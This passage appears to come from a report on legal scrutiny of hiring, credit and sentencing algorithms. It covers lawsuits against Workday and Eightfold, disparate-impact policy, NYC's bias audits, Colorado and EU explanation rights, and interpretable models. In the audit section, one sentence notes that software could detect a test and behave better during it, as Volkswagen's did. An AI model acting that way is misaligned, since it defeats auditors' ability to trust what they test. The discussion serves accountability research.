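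The March order also dismissed the claims under California law and one plaintiff's disability claim, but the plaintiffs rewrote both and Lin allowed them to proceed on June 22. Maatman, Brown and Underwood (2026) explain her reasons in *California Federal Court Grants In Part And Denies In Part Workday's Motion*. California's discrimination law could cover applicants in other states because Workday allegedly designs and runs the tools from its California headquarters. A company that screens applicants on an employer's behalf is also directly liable under that law for its own actions, so the plaintiffs need not show that the employer broke the law. The disability claim alleges that the software can treat medical leave, or work patterns typical of recovery from an illness, as a sign of poor health. Lin dismissed a claim about Asian American applicants because the plaintiffs had added it without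 permission.

Workday calls the allegations false. In a statement quoted in Claims Journal's *Workday Must Face California Lawsuit Over AI Bias in Job Screening Tools* (2026), the company said it tests its products rigorously, its tools do not make hiring decisions, and they consider qualifications, not "protected traits like race, age, or disability". The last point would be a good answer to a claim of disparate treatment but is a weak answer to a claim of disparate impact, because a model can disadvantage a group without having the trait as an input. Arnold and colleagues' bail model excluded race and still released Black defendants less often than white defendants of equal risk.

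None of these rulings decides whether the software discriminates. If the plaintiffs get Workday's data, they will have many more hiring decisions to analyse than most discrimination plaintiffs, so they could detect a very small gap. With a million applicants in each age group and a selection rate of about 5%, chance would produce a gap of 0.1 percentage points less than once in 500 tries. But selection rates of 5% and 4.9% give an impact ratio of 0.98, and Workday would call that gap trivial. Age claims are also easier to defend against than race claims, because the employer only has to show that it relied on a reasonable factor other than age, not that the practice was a business necessity.

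### Disputing a score without proving bias

In January 2026 two job applicants in California, Erin Kistler and Sruti Bhaumik, brought a different kind of claim against Eightfold AI, whose software ranks applicants for employers such as Microsoft and PayPal. Their lawyers' *Class Action Complaint for Violations of the Fair Credit Reporting Act* (Outten & Golden and Towards Justice) alleges that Eightfold gathers information about applicants from outside sources and scores each applicant from 0 to 5 on "likelihood of success". Applicants may not know that the company exists, and employers often reject low scorers before a person reads their applications.

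The Fair Credit Reporting Act of 1970 covers employment as well as credit. Its definition of a consumer report includes any communication from a consumer reporting agency about someone's character or personal characteristics that a business will use in deciding whether to employ her. An agency is anyone who, for a fee, regularly assembles or evaluates information on consumers to supply such reports to others. A person can see her file and dispute mistakes. An employer that plans to reject her because of a report must first give her a copy. During the debate in 1970, one speaker warned that "a stolid and unthinking machine" could make people unemployable.

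If the Act covers Eightfold, the plaintiffs will have to show that it skipped the required procedures, but not that its scores disadvantage anybody. The Act provides for damages of $100 to $1,000 per wilful violation, as the National Law Review notes, which add up quickly for a company that claims to have profiles of more than a billion people.

Eightfold replies that it sells software that employers run for their own use, and that it does not compile dossiers from third parties or sell reports. In April 2026 it asked a federal court to dismiss the case. The court had not ruled when Eightfold filed its last supporting brief in July, according to MLex's *Eightfold AI files reply in support of dismissing US privacy case* (2026). Much depends on where the data come from. In 2024 the CFPB issued guidance that a company might count as an agency if it scored workers using data from other employers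 or public sources, but the Trump administration withdrew it in May 2025, according to FindLaw. Eightfold says its platform uses only what candidates choose to share and what its customers provide, but the complaint quotes Eightfold marketing that mentions "public sources like career sites, job boards, and resume databases".

TechTarget's *The legal mistake courts should avoid in Eightfold AI lawsuit* (2026) argues that legislators, rather than courts applying a decades-old statute, should decide how far developers are responsible. The objection has some merit, because a right to correct a file is hard to apply to a prediction. It would be harder for an applicant to dispute that people with her history tend to leave early than to point out that the system has the wrong dates for her last job.

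Still, the plaintiffs are claiming a right that applicants have never had against an employer's own recruiters. The Act regulates companies that report on people to others, so it does not cover a recruiter's private opinion of a candidate. If the plaintiffs' theory succeeds, applicants scored by a vendor's software will be able to see more of what counted against them than applicants rejected by a recruiter.

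### Two settlements

Two other cases against software have ended in settlements. The EEOC alleged that iTutorGroup, an online tutoring company, had programmed its application software to reject women aged 55 or over and men aged 60 or over. An applicant had discovered this by submitting the same application twice with different dates of birth and getting an interview only when she appeared younger. She had run a counterfactual query without access to the program. Intent was not in doubt, because somebody had written the age limits down. The company denied wrongdoing and paid $365,000 in 2023.

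*Louis v. SafeRent* began when Mary Louis, a Black woman in Massachusetts, was refused an apartment because of a score that predicted whether she would be a good tenant. The score relied on credit history and ignored her voucher, under which a housing agency would pay most of her rent. No rule mentioned race, but the plaintiffs alleged that the score had a disparate impact on Black and Hispanic renters. SafeRent settled in 2024 for about $2.3 million without admitting fault, and agreed not to score voucher holders for five years unless an independent body had validated the score. The iTutorGroup case would be as strong today as it was then, but Louis's relied on disparate impact doctrine, which the federal government has since abandoned.

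### The federal retreat from disparate impact

On April 23, 2025, President Trump signed Executive Order 14281, which directed agencies to stop using disparate impact in civil rights enforcement as far as the law allows. According to the order, employers who can be liable for any gap between groups will start hiring by race to avoid such gaps. In 2024, the EEOC had supported Mobley against Workday's motion to dismiss, citing its own guidance on hiring software. The EEOC later deleted that guidance, and both the agency and the Justice Department dropped the disparate impact theory.

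In an opinion of June 9, 2026, the Justice Department goes further and declares the EEOC's existing guidelines on disparate impact unconstitutional. According to Sullivan & Cromwell's *DOJ Issues Opinion on Disparate-Impact Liability* (2026), the department argues that a statistical gap should count only as a way to "smoke out intentional discrimination", and that liability for the gap itself pushes employers towards racial quotas. It would therefore require plaintiffs to identify the specific practice that caused the gap and to offer an alternative that works equally well with less impact. An employer would only have to show that its practice rationally served a valid business purpose. The department presumes that aptitude tests, background checks and similar neutral tools are job related.

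The worry about quotas has some basis. In Kleinberg and colleagues' simulation of college admissions, the algorithm admitted more Black students only when it could use race, and a lender that looks for a less discriminatory model compares versions by their results for each group. But an employer has always been able to keep a practice that the job requires, whatever its effect, and an employer that chooses a fairer screener still applies the same rule to every applicant. Congress also wrote disparate impact into Title VII in 1991 and put the burden of justifying a practice on the employer, so a presumption in the employer's favour is hard to reconcile with the statute. *AI Hiring Lawsuits Shaping Employment Law* (Mills, 2026) reports that attorneys general from 14 states issued joint guidance in September 2026 calling the disparate impact doctrine lawful and constitutional.

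A discrimination case against software may meet some of the Justice Department's conditions more easily than one against human discretion. A screening program is a specific practice almost by definition, and an expert with access to it can train and measure alternatives. In Kleinberg and colleagues' hypothetical lawsuit, the real estate company could say that predicting one year's sales served a valid business purpose, but the plaintiff could still offer the two-year model as an alternative. Someone suing over managers' general impressions would struggle to offer a comparable alternative.

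The change to lending law binds more firmly because it came through a formal rule. Regulation B now provides that the Equal Credit Opportunity Act does not cover disparate impact. Since July 21, 2026, criteria that are neutral on their face have been unlawful only if a lender designs or applies them as stand-ins for a protected trait, intending to advantage or disadvantage people, as Cooley's *CFPB Finalizes Significant Changes to Regulation B* (2026) explains. The CFPB argues that the Act, unlike the Fair Housing Act, never authorised tests based on effects. Consumer advocates and Democratic lawmakers objected that claims would become much harder to bring just as lenders are handing more decisions to AI. In Bloomberg Government's *US Fair Lending Enforcement Curbed Under Trump CFPB's Final Rule* (2026), Brad Lipton, a former senior CFPB official, called the rule "an open invitation" to large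 banks and technology firms to discriminate by race.

The National Fair Housing Alliance and three other organisations sued to overturn the rule in May 2026. Two of them, BLDS and SolasAI, help companies find and reduce bias in their models, so they have a commercial interest as well as a legal one. The plaintiffs did not ask the court to suspend the rule during the case, and written arguments will continue until January 12, 2027. Consumer Finance Monitor (2026) expects the losing side to appeal and thinks the Supreme Court may well agree with the CFPB, because the Act lacks the wording that usually supports disparate impact claims. The government's argument from the text is stronger under the Act than under Title VII.

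For now, what plaintiffs can still use depends on the decision they are challenging:

| Decision | Position of federal agencies | What remains for private plaintiffs and states |
|---|---|---|
| Hiring | The EEOC and Justice Department no longer enforce disparate impact | Title VII, age and disability law; state laws such as California's |
| Mortgages | The executive order discourages enforcement | The Fair Housing Act and state fair lending laws |
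| Other consumer credit | The CFPB's rule rejects disparate impact | State fair lending laws; federal claims are doubtful unless a court overturns the rule |

The Justice Department's opinion does not bind courts, and it mainly concerns race, not age claims like Mobley's. An applicant with the money or the lawyers to sue an employer has so far lost little legal protection, but she can no longer count on a government agency to investigate for free.

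### Why intent is harder to allege against software

Under the new Regulation B, a claim will need evidence of intentional bias, such as emails and other documents, according to Bloomberg Government. Loan officers and managers sometimes leave such evidence when they make remarks or contradict themselves, and testers can catch them treating two similar customers differently. But a learned model's weights come from its training data, and its builders may have written nothing about race.

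Massachusetts could challenge the student lender Earnest's alleged use of college default rates by measuring which borrowers it disadvantaged. Under an intent standard, the state would have needed to show that Earnest chose the input to disadvantage Black and Hispanic borrowers. Proof that Earnest knew about the effect might not have been enough, because the Supreme Court held in *Personnel Administrator v. Feeney* (1979) that discriminatory intent means acting "because of" the harm to a group, not merely "in spite of" it. *Feeney* was a constitutional case, but courts often borrow its definition in other cases.

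Mobley's case has already followed this pattern, since his intent claims failed and his impact claims survived. According to Law and the Workplace, one weakness Lin identified in the first complaint was that Mobley had not properly alleged that he disclosed his protected traits to Workday. A recruiter who meets a candidate can see roughly how old he is, but a plaintiff who accuses a program of intentional age discrimination has to explain how it could have detected his age and whose intention it was carrying out.

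An exception is a program that takes the trait or the name as an input, because changing that input can produce better evidence than cross-examination, as it did against iTutorGroup. If a test like Gao and colleagues' showed GPT-3.5-turbo accepting only the candidate with the white name in many matched pairs, an employer using the model would find it hard to deny that race had affected its answers. It is unsettled whether a court would call this intentional discrimination, because the employer might truthfully say that it did not know.

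An intent standard could also make employers less willing to check for bias. A company that fears a disparate impact suit benefits from an audit that reveals a gap, because it can fix the problem before anyone sues. If the main risk is an accusation of intent, the same audit is evidence that the company knew about the gap. Labour economists told Bloomberg Government (*DOJ Unintentional Bias Memo Confounds Employers on Hiring Tests*, 2026) that fewer new clients had been asking for broad audits in recent years, though others advised employers to keep measuring because private plaintiffs and states can still bring disparate impact claims. The EEOC has also proposed to stop requiring employers to report the race and sex of their workforces, which would leave outsiders with less data for detecting gaps.

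The change affects cases against software most because a plaintiff can't examine a program or its training data until her complaint has survived a motion to dismiss. Mobley's complaint survived because he could allege an effect without knowing its cause. If he had been able to allege only intent, the case would have ended in July 2024, before Workday had to hand over anything about how its software scored him.

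## Who is allowed to look inside?

Most rejected applicants, unlike Derek Mobley, never sue, so what they can find out depends on what the law lets them see without a lawsuit. In New York City, that may be a table of percentages on an employer's website. In the European Union, regulators will be able to demand a program's training data and sometimes its source code.

### What an auditor can learn from each level of access

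Suppose an auditor wants to know whether an insurer's screening program treats women fairly when they apply to be claims clerks. If she has only a published summary of selection rates, she can see whether women advance less often than men, provided the figures are right. She can't check the figures or find out what causes any gap.

With black-box access, she can submit her own applications and see the scores. She can also run counterfactual queries, including on kinds of applicant the insurer has never had. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) argues that an informative audit needs at least this much access, because it produces concrete evidence about the particular system being audited. The method is the same whether the program is a points table or a large language model.

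Casper, Ezell and colleagues (2024) argue in *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* that auditors often need to see more than a system's inputs and outputs. An auditor who sees only these finds only the faults she thinks to test for. Even a screener with 20 yes-or-no inputs can receive more than a million (2²⁰) different applications, and Rotterdam's welfare model had 315 inputs. A developer could also write a program that detects a test and behaves better during it, as Volkswagen did with the software in its diesel cars. When the auditor finds a fault, the outputs seldom show what caused it, and explanations inferred from outputs alone can be wrong.

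Casper and colleagues therefore recommend inside access. An auditor who has a model's weights can calculate which small changes to an application would move the score most, instead of guessing. She can also use the training data and development records to see what the developer chose to predict, tested and knew. They argue that companies can allow this access without losing their secrets, for example by having auditors work through a restricted connection or in a secure room.

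| Access | What an auditor can establish | What she still can't establish |
|---|---|---|
| Published summary | Selection rates by group, if the figures are right | The cause, or what happened to any one applicant |
| Black-box access | How the score changes when one input changes | Faults she didn't think to test for; how real applicants fared |
| Records and training data | What the developer chose to predict, from whose history, and how real applicants fared | The exact calculation behind a score |
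| Weights and code | The exact calculation, including any hidden instruction | Why the developer built it that way |

For hiring and credit, the records are probably more useful than the weights. The plaintiff in Kleinberg and colleagues' hypothetical lawsuit won by showing that the company had chosen to predict one year's sales rather than two. Even after months of study, an expert with only the weights might not have learned that the company had made this choice.

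### What the law reveals about human decisions

Someone who challenges an official's decision can have rights that no access to software provides. In *Goldberg v. Kelly* (1970), the US Supreme Court held that a state must give a person a hearing before cutting off her welfare payments. She can present her case in person and cross-examine the witnesses against her, and the official who decides must state the reasons and evidence for the decision. Judges also put their rulings on the record, where a higher court can read them.

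Private employers have to disclose much less. In the United States they generally don't have to give a rejected applicant any reason, though a lender must, in an adverse-action notice. Federal rules require most employers to keep applications for a year, and longer if someone files a discrimination charge. Lenders must keep consumer applications for 25 months. If an applicant sues, her lawyers can obtain the file and question the recruiter under oath.

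Europeans can often see the file without suing. In *Nowak* (2017), the EU's Court of Justice held that an examiner's comments on a trainee accountant's exam paper were the trainee's personal data, so he had a right of access to them. The same reasoning should cover any notes an interviewer wrote about a job applicant.

But the law often protects an official's actual thinking. In *United States v. Morgan* (1941), lawyers had questioned the Secretary of Agriculture about how he had set fees at the Kansas City stockyards, including how much of the evidence he had read. The Supreme Court ruled that he should never have been questioned this way, just as a judge could not be. Courts have since made exceptions, mainly for officials who leave no explanation or who seem to have acted in bad faith. So a benefits claimant can usually get the official's stated reasons but can't test whether they were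 the real ones. This protection doesn't extend to a program's calculations, which companies instead keep closed by calling them trade secrets.

### Two courts and two secret formulas

In 2013 Wisconsin prosecutors charged Eric Loomis over a drive-by shooting. He denied taking part but pleaded guilty to fleeing an officer and driving a car without its owner's consent. The report prepared for his sentencing included COMPAS scores that rated him a high risk, and the judge mentioned them when sending him to prison for six years. Loomis argued that he couldn't challenge the accuracy of the scores, because the company that made COMPAS kept the weight of each factor secret.

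Wisconsin's Supreme Court rejected Loomis's appeal in *State v. Loomis* (2016). It reasoned that he could check the answers and public records that went into the scores, and that the judge had other grounds for the sentence. But checking the inputs is a weak safeguard. In Arkansas, a disabled person could have confirmed every answer on her assessment and still received too few hours of care, because the mistake was in the code. The judge in Loomis's case had said he would have imposed the same sentence without COMPAS. He may have been right, but Nisbett and Wilson's experiments suggest that people are often wrong about what influenced them.

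The court did bar judges from using the scores to decide whether to imprison someone or for how long. It also required every report that contains the scores to warn that the company keeps its method secret and that studies have raised questions about how the scores treat minorities. Justice Shirley Abrahamson complained in a separate opinion that the court's lack of understanding of COMPAS had been a significant problem. Her colleagues had refused to let the company file a brief.

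A federal judge in Texas was less willing to accept a secret formula. Houston's school district rated its teachers with software from the SAS Institute that compared their pupils' test results with predicted results. The district could dismiss teachers whose ratings were low. It admitted that teachers had no way to reproduce their scores, and it had told them that it couldn't correct one score without rerunning the analysis for everyone, which might change other teachers' scores.

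In *Houston Federation of Teachers v. Houston Independent School District* (2017), the judge let the teachers take to trial their claim that this denied them due process. He rejected their other constitutional claims. The district settled that October and agreed not to dismiss teachers on the basis of scores they couldn't verify.

The two rulings conflict less than they seem to. Loomis's judge gave several reasons for the sentence, whereas a Houston teacher could lose her job largely because of a low rating. The Texas ruling also came before trial and binds no other court. Neither ruling let the people who had been scored see the formula. The Texas judge wrote that if an agency's secret algorithm is incompatible with due process, the remedy is to overturn the policy and keep the algorithm secret. That protected Houston's teachers from future dismissals, but nobody found out how many of the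 old scores were wrong.

### New York's compulsory audits

A law can require an audit without waiting for anyone to sue. New York City's Local Law 144 is the best test of this so far, and the results are poor. Gerchick and colleagues tried to collect every bias audit employers published between July 2023, when the law took effect, and early November 2024. The city kept no central list, so six researchers spent hundreds of hours on the search, many of them looking through company websites. They found 116 audits in 44 reports. Only about 2% of Fortune 500 companies had published one, although an industry survey found that more than 98% use software to manage applications.

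Many of the others may have had no duty to publish. DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026) explains that the law covers a tool only if the employer relies on it alone, gives it more weight than any other criterion, or lets it overrule human judgement. Employers decide for themselves whether the law applies to them. An outsider can't distinguish a company that lets recruiters make the final decision from one that ignores the law, which earlier researchers called "null compliance".

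The audits that do exist are hard to learn from. An employer may publish one that pools data from several companies and includes little or none of the employer's own data. If there isn't enough real data, the auditor may use test data. In some cases auditors produced applicants' scores with a random number generator, so the results contain no information about the tool. Just over half of the 116 audits reported at least one impact ratio below 0.8, but the law sets no pass mark, so the employers could keep using those tools.

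A bigger problem is that 83% of the audits lacked the race or sex of some applicants. Gerchick and colleagues worked out how much this could matter by supposing that everyone with missing data belonged to one group:

lowest possible selection rate = selected / (applied + missing)

highest possible selection rate = (selected + missing) / (applied + missing)

Suppose 500 of 1,000 men and 450 of 1,000 women advance, and another 400 applicants didn't state their sex. The published impact ratio for women is 0.45 / 0.5 = 0.9. If all 400 were women and none advanced, the women's rate would be 450 / 1,400, or 32%, and the ratio would be 0.64. If all 400 were women who advanced, the ratio would be 1.21. In the real audits, 70% of the impact ratios could have been below 0.8 on the worst assumption. Gerchick and colleagues accept that this assumption is unrealistic. When they instead divided the applicants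 with missing data between groups in the same proportions as the other applicants, the figure fell to 28%.

Employers don't have to keep old audits online either. Some replaced the old audit with the new one at the same web address. The researchers had to drop one report from their data because it was removed from the website before they had saved a proper copy.

In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller published an audit of the city's enforcement of the law up to June of that year and called it ineffective. According to DLA Piper, the city's consumer and worker protection department relied on complaints, but 75% of the auditors' test calls to the city's hotline never reached the department. The department had reviewed the published audits of 32 companies and found one problem, while the Comptroller's staff found at least 17 potential problems in the same set. The department had not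 followed its own enforcement workbook or consulted the city's technology office.

A complaint-based system was likely to fail here, because a rejected applicant seldom knows whether a program screened her. The 17 potential problems are more worrying, since the Comptroller's staff found them without access to any of the models. The city agreed to most of the recommendations, including interviews with employers and demonstrations of their tools where appropriate. In *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements*, DCI Consulting tells employers to prepare for stronger enforcement. The firm has an interest in saying so, because it produced a fifth of the reports that Gerchick and colleagues collected.

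### What Colorado gave up and what it kept

Colorado's 2024 AI Act would have gone much further by requiring companies to take reasonable care to avoid discrimination by high-risk systems, run a risk-management programme, assess each system's impact and notify the attorney general of certain problems. Businesses called it too complex, Elon Musk's xAI sued to block it, and it never took effect. On May 14, 2026, Governor Jared Polis signed a replacement, SB 26-189. The new law removes all four duties (Davis Wright Tremaine, *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute*, 2026), so companies don't have to look for bias before someone complains.

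The Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 26-189* (2026) applies to decisions made from January 1, 2027. It covers software that materially influences decisions about jobs, loans, housing, insurance and public benefits, among other things. A company must tell people that it uses such software. If it turns someone down, it has 30 days to describe in plain language the decision and the software's part in it. That person can then ask for the program's name, version number and developer, and for the kinds and sources of personal data it used.

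She can also correct false facts about herself, but not the score the program derived from them, and she can request a human review "to the extent commercially reasonable". The reviewer must look at the underlying evidence, have authority to override the decision, and not simply default to the program's output. This is a better definition of human review than most, and it would have excluded clerks in Michigan who only clicked a button. But a large employer that rejects thousands of applicants a week may well argue that reviewing them all is not commercially reasonable.

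A company can describe the software's role in a decision without explaining why the decision was made. The attorney general's draft rules of August 2026 would have required companies to state the principal reasons for each outcome. Fisher Phillips warned employers in *Colorado Releases Proposed Rulebook for AI-Assisted Hiring and Employment Decisions* (2026) that they wouldn't be able to use a tool if its vendor couldn't supply those reasons. The office revised the draft in October. In *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act* (2026), Crenshaw objects on behalf of the US Chamber of Commerce that several provisions still exceed the statute. He also complains that companies have only an informal assurance that enforcement will focus at first on "egregious and intentional violations".

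Companies must keep records for three years, but only those reasonably necessary to prove that they complied. These may include version numbers and logs of changes, but the law doesn't mention keeping the training data or a working copy of the program. An investigator in 2028 might therefore learn that version 4.2 rejected the claims clerk but be unable to run it. Companies may also withhold trade secrets if they tell the person that they are withholding something.

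The exemptions include some technologies for preventing fraud, so a program like Michigan's might not be covered at all. Only the attorney general can enforce the law, usually after giving the company 60 days to fix the problem, a grace period that ends in 2030. Legislators budgeted $46,190 for the first year and assumed the work would need 0.4 of a full-time employee. Enforcement may also start late, because a federal court in the xAI case ordered the attorney general not to enforce the old law or any replacement until two weeks after it rules on the company's request for an injunction. As of November 20, Zweifel-Keegan (2026), in *A view from DC*, still expected the law to take effect on January 1, the same day as new California rules on automated decisions.

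### Europe's right to an explanation

EU data protection law restricts decisions based solely on automated processing and entitles people to "meaningful information about the logic involved". For years, credit agencies could say that these rules didn't apply to them, because they only supplied a score and the bank made the decision. But the bank didn't know how the agency had calculated the score.

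The Court of Justice closed that gap in December 2023. After a lender turned her down, a German woman asked the credit agency SCHUFA how it had scored her. SCHUFA told her the score and described its method in general terms, but kept the weights secret. The Court held that producing the score is itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. In that case, the agency can no longer argue that only the lender made a decision. It remains unclear how heavily a lender must rely on the score, and a bank that treats it as one factor among many can argue that the rule doesn't apply.

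In February 2025 the Court decided what the explanation must contain. An Austrian mobile phone company had refused a customer a €10-a-month contract after an automated credit check by Dun & Bradstreet. The Court held that she was entitled to know, in a form she could understand, the procedure and principles actually applied to her data. A complicated formula would not be enough, but it might suffice to tell her to what extent different personal data would have changed the result.

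Under the Court's ruling, an ordinary customer can ask how the decision would have changed if her data had been different. But the company runs this counterfactual query, and she has to trust its answer. If the company claims that the explanation would reveal trade secrets, it must show the material to a regulator or court, which weighs the company's interest in secrecy against the customer's interest in an explanation. The Court ruled out laws that automatically put trade secrets first. An American in Loomis's position has no comparable right to have someone independent examine the formula.

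The EU's AI Act adds duties that apply before anyone asks for information. It classes most software for hiring, credit scoring, public benefits and the courts as high-risk. Developers must document the design and data of these systems, keep the documentation for ten years and build in automatic logging. Employers and other users must keep the logs for at least six months. Regulators can demand the training data and, if testing and other evidence aren't enough, the source code.

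These duties were due to apply from August 2, 2026. An amending regulation moved the date to December 2, 2027 for uses such as employment and credit assessment, as the National Law Review reports. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) explains that technical standards and the national bodies that would check compliance were not ready. The amended text, reproduced in the Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), also exempts systems already on the market unless their design changes significantly after December 2, 2027. An employer that buys a screening program in November 2027 and leaves its design unchanged could stay outside the rules indefinitely. Public authorities have until August 2030 to make such systems comply.

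Article 86 of the Act entitles people to "clear and meaningful explanations" of a high-risk system's role in a decision and of the decision's main elements, according to Springlex's *Article 86 Right to explanation of individual decision-making* (2024). It covers decisions a person makes based on the software's output, which the data protection rule often doesn't. The amendments postpone three sections of the Act, and Article 86 is in none of them. Steptoe's *EU AI Act Amendments Enter Into Force* notes that dates the amendments don't address stay the same, so the right should have applied since August 2, 2026. But the amendments do postpone the rules that define a high-risk system, so a company could argue that no system counts as high-risk until December 2027 and that it doesn't have to give explanations before then.

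One amendment helps auditors immediately by letting companies use sensitive data, such as ethnicity, to look for bias in a wider range of systems if no other data would do. But it doesn't require anyone to check for bias, and companies must delete the sensitive data once they have corrected the bias, so a later investigator couldn't repeat the calculation.

### Public registers of algorithms

These rights are little use to someone who doesn't know that a program exists. Some governments therefore publish lists of the algorithms they use and briefly describe what each one is for, what data it uses and how staff are involved.

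Britain launched a standard for publishing records of the algorithmic tools used by public bodies in 2021, and made it compulsory for central government departments in 2024. Parliament's Public Accounts Committee complained that the register had only 33 entries by January 2025. By then the Public Law Project, the charity that obtained the welfare department's fairness analysis, had compiled its own list of more than 50 government tools, partly through freedom-of-information requests.

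The Dutch government opened its register in December 2022, after the childcare benefits scandal. It has more entries than Britain's, but publication was voluntary. When the Netherlands Court of Audit asked 70 central government bodies about AI in 2024, they reported 433 systems, only 5% of which were in the register. The register also lists simpler algorithms, which the survey didn't cover, so the 5% figure doesn't measure how complete the register is as a whole.

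New York City publishes a list too, and its March 2026 edition included a record number of tools. Route Fifty's *State audit finds room for improvement in NYC’s AI governance* (2026) reports that state auditors criticised the city for relying on agencies to declare what they use. An agency can leave out its fraud filter if it doesn't regard the filter as AI or prefers not to mention it.

### Could anyone rerun last year's decision?

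No regime described here imposes in full the record-keeping duty on which Kleinberg and colleagues' case for algorithms depended:

| Regime | What companies must keep or produce | Who can see it | Could someone rerun an old decision? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Local Law 144 | A yearly summary of selection rates | Anyone | No |
| Colorado's SB 26-189, from January 2027 | Proof of compliance, for three years | The attorney general; the person affected gets a description | Only if the company happened to keep the program |
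| EU data protection law | An explanation on request | The person affected; a regulator or court for trade secrets | Only if the company happened to keep the program |
| EU AI Act, from December 2027 | Documentation for ten years, logs for at least six months | Regulators | Perhaps, if the logs include the application and the developer kept that version |

The AI Act comes closest, but it gives the material to regulators, who will have many systems to watch. Six months is also a short time to keep it, since the claims clerk may not suspect discrimination until she hears a year later that the insurer hired only men. In the United States, a lawsuit still reveals more than any of the transparency laws, because a judge can order a company to hand over the program and its data. But the duty to preserve evidence usually begins only when the company expects a lawsuit, and by then it may have retrained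 the model several times.

An applicant whom a recruiter rejects without using software can find out even less. Local Law 144, SB 26-189 and the AI Act do not cover that decision, and a European who asks for the interview notes may find there are none. Legal rights to see how software decides are limited, but outside benefits offices and courtrooms they are already better than the rights to see how people decide.

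Companies have good reasons not to keep everything. Training data can include rejected applicants' work histories and gaps for illness, and data protection law requires companies to delete personal data they no longer need. But an employer could keep each version of its screener, which holds far less personal information than the training data, and store each application until the applicant's time to sue runs out. A regulator could then run the applicant's counterfactual query for her, giving her an independent answer without showing her the company's formula.

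## Have opaque learned models erased the advantage?

Storing every version of a screening program only helps if an investigator can learn something from the stored copies. If the program is a points table, she can read off what the employer rewarded. But if an insurer screens its claims clerks with a large language model, the stored copy is billions of numbers, and she can't tell from reading them how the model treats a woman with a career break.

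Someone who calls software inspectable may mean that a person can read its rule, rerun it on altered cases, explain a single decision, or be sure that the system under test is the one in use. Large learned models have lost some of these properties and kept others, so their opacity alone doesn't defeat the argument that programs are easier to question than people.

| Decision-maker | Can someone read the rule? | Can someone rerun altered cases? | Can someone explain one decision? | Is the tested system the one in use? |
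|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rule-based program | Yes, with the code and some patience | Yes | Yes, by pointing to the rule | Yes, if the agency kept the version |
| Simple risk score | Yes | Yes, even by hand | Yes, by listing the points | Yes, if the agency kept the formula |
| Large learned model | No | Yes, thousands of times | Only roughly | Often uncertain |
| Official with discretion | No | Only with fictitious cases, and never the same case afresh | In the official's own words, which may be wrong | No, because people learn, tire and change their minds |

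Readability matters less than it may seem. Anyone with access could read the rules of the benefits systems in Michigan and Australia, yet both systems did harm for years. Losing readability is still a disadvantage, but in some fields employers and agencies can keep it.

### Does a model have to be opaque?

Rudin (2018), in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, argues that organisations often use opaque models where a readable one would predict just as well. Her best-known example competes with COMPAS, the commercial risk score that ProPublica audited. It predicts whether a defendant will be arrested within two years:

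1. If the defendant is a man aged 18 to 20, predict an arrest.
2. Otherwise, if the defendant is 21 to 23 and has two or three prior offences, predict an arrest.
3. Otherwise, if the defendant has more than three prior offences, predict an arrest.
4. Otherwise, predict no arrest.

On the Broward County data, this list had similar error rates to COMPAS, which requires more than 130 pieces of information. It looks like a rule of thumb, but it is a learned model. An algorithm called CORELS searched for the list that minimised this sum:

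share of cases misclassified + λ × number of rules

The developer chooses λ, the penalty for each extra rule. If λ is 0.01, the algorithm adds a rule only if that rule cuts the error rate by at least one percentage point. Checking every possible list would take too long, but CORELS rules out large groups of lists at once, and it found the best one for Broward County in under a minute.

A defendant's lawyer can see at once that the list predicts an arrest for a 19-year-old man with no record but not for a 19-year-old woman with none, and can challenge that distinction, which a court may not accept. Short rules are also harder to apply wrongly. If clerks make a mistake in 1% of entries, about 73% of 130-entry forms will contain at least one mistake (1 − 0.99¹³⁰).

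Matching COMPAS is a modest achievement, because COMPAS is right only about 65% of the time. Based on the company's documentation, Rudin thinks the formula is simple enough that people could understand it if the company published it. Outsiders can't read COMPAS because it is secret, and a legislature could end that secrecy, as California has for its pretrial tools. Publishing a language model's weights, by contrast, would not make the model readable.

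Rudin's claim about accuracy is strongest for tables of meaningful facts, such as age, income and missed payments. With such data, she reports, complex methods often predict no better than simple ones. In her work on predicting failures in New York City's electricity grid, the algorithms differed by at most 1%, and the team gained more by using readable models to find mistakes in the data. Complex models have a large advantage with images. Rudin believes that developers can build some interpretability into image models too, but her evidence for short rules doesn't cover images or the unedited CVs that employers give to language models.

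As a compromise, an employer could use a language model to extract facts from each CV, such as years of experience, and then score those facts by adding up points from a published table. The extraction would still be opaque, but an applicant could check the extracted facts against her CV.

Readable models cost more to build because they take expert time and harder computation. Companies also struggle to charge a licence fee for three rules that anyone can copy. Rudin therefore suggests banning opaque models from certain high-stakes decisions wherever an equally accurate readable model exists. *Interpretable Machine Learning* (2021), which she co-wrote, puts the burden of proof on whoever uses the opaque model, and predicts that few such models would survive. A weaker version of her proposal would only require companies to report how accurate a readable model would have been. That seems a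 sensible minimum for bail and credit, where the data already come as a table.

### Several true reasons for one refusal

A lender that keeps its complex model still has to give rejected applicants a reason. It usually relies on a post-hoc explanation, most commonly feature attribution, which assigns each input a share of the score.

Suppose a lender approves anyone who scores at least 50. A typical approved applicant has low debt and a long credit history, and scores 70. A woman with high debt and a short history scores 30. To find out how much each fact contributed to the 40-point difference, the lender scores the two combinations in between:

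| Debt | Credit history | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Low | Long | 70 |
| High | Long | 60 |
| Low | Short | 65 |
| High | Short | 30 |

Starting from the typical applicant, raising the debt first costs 10 points. Raising it after shortening the history costs 35. SHAP, a widely used method, averages over every order in which the inputs could change:

debt: (10 + 35) / 2 = 22.5 points

history: (5 + 30) / 2 = 17.5 points

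The two add up to the full 40, and the lender's letter would name debt as the main reason. With 20 inputs there are more than a million combinations, so the software usually has to take shortcuts. The result also depends on whom the lender compares her with. If it used the average of all applicants, many of whom have high debt, history might be the main reason instead.

Another popular method, LIME, makes small changes to the applicant's details and fits a simple formula to the resulting scores. Suppose the model treats all debt above 40% of income alike, and the applicant's is 60%. Small changes to her debt won't change the score, so the formula will give debt almost no weight. If the lender sets LIME to make changes large enough to bring her debt below 40%, the formula will give debt more weight.

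A third approach is to tell the applicant what would have got her the loan. She would have scored 65 with low debt or 60 with a long history, and either change would have been enough. The lender can therefore truthfully give either her debt or her history as the reason for refusing her.

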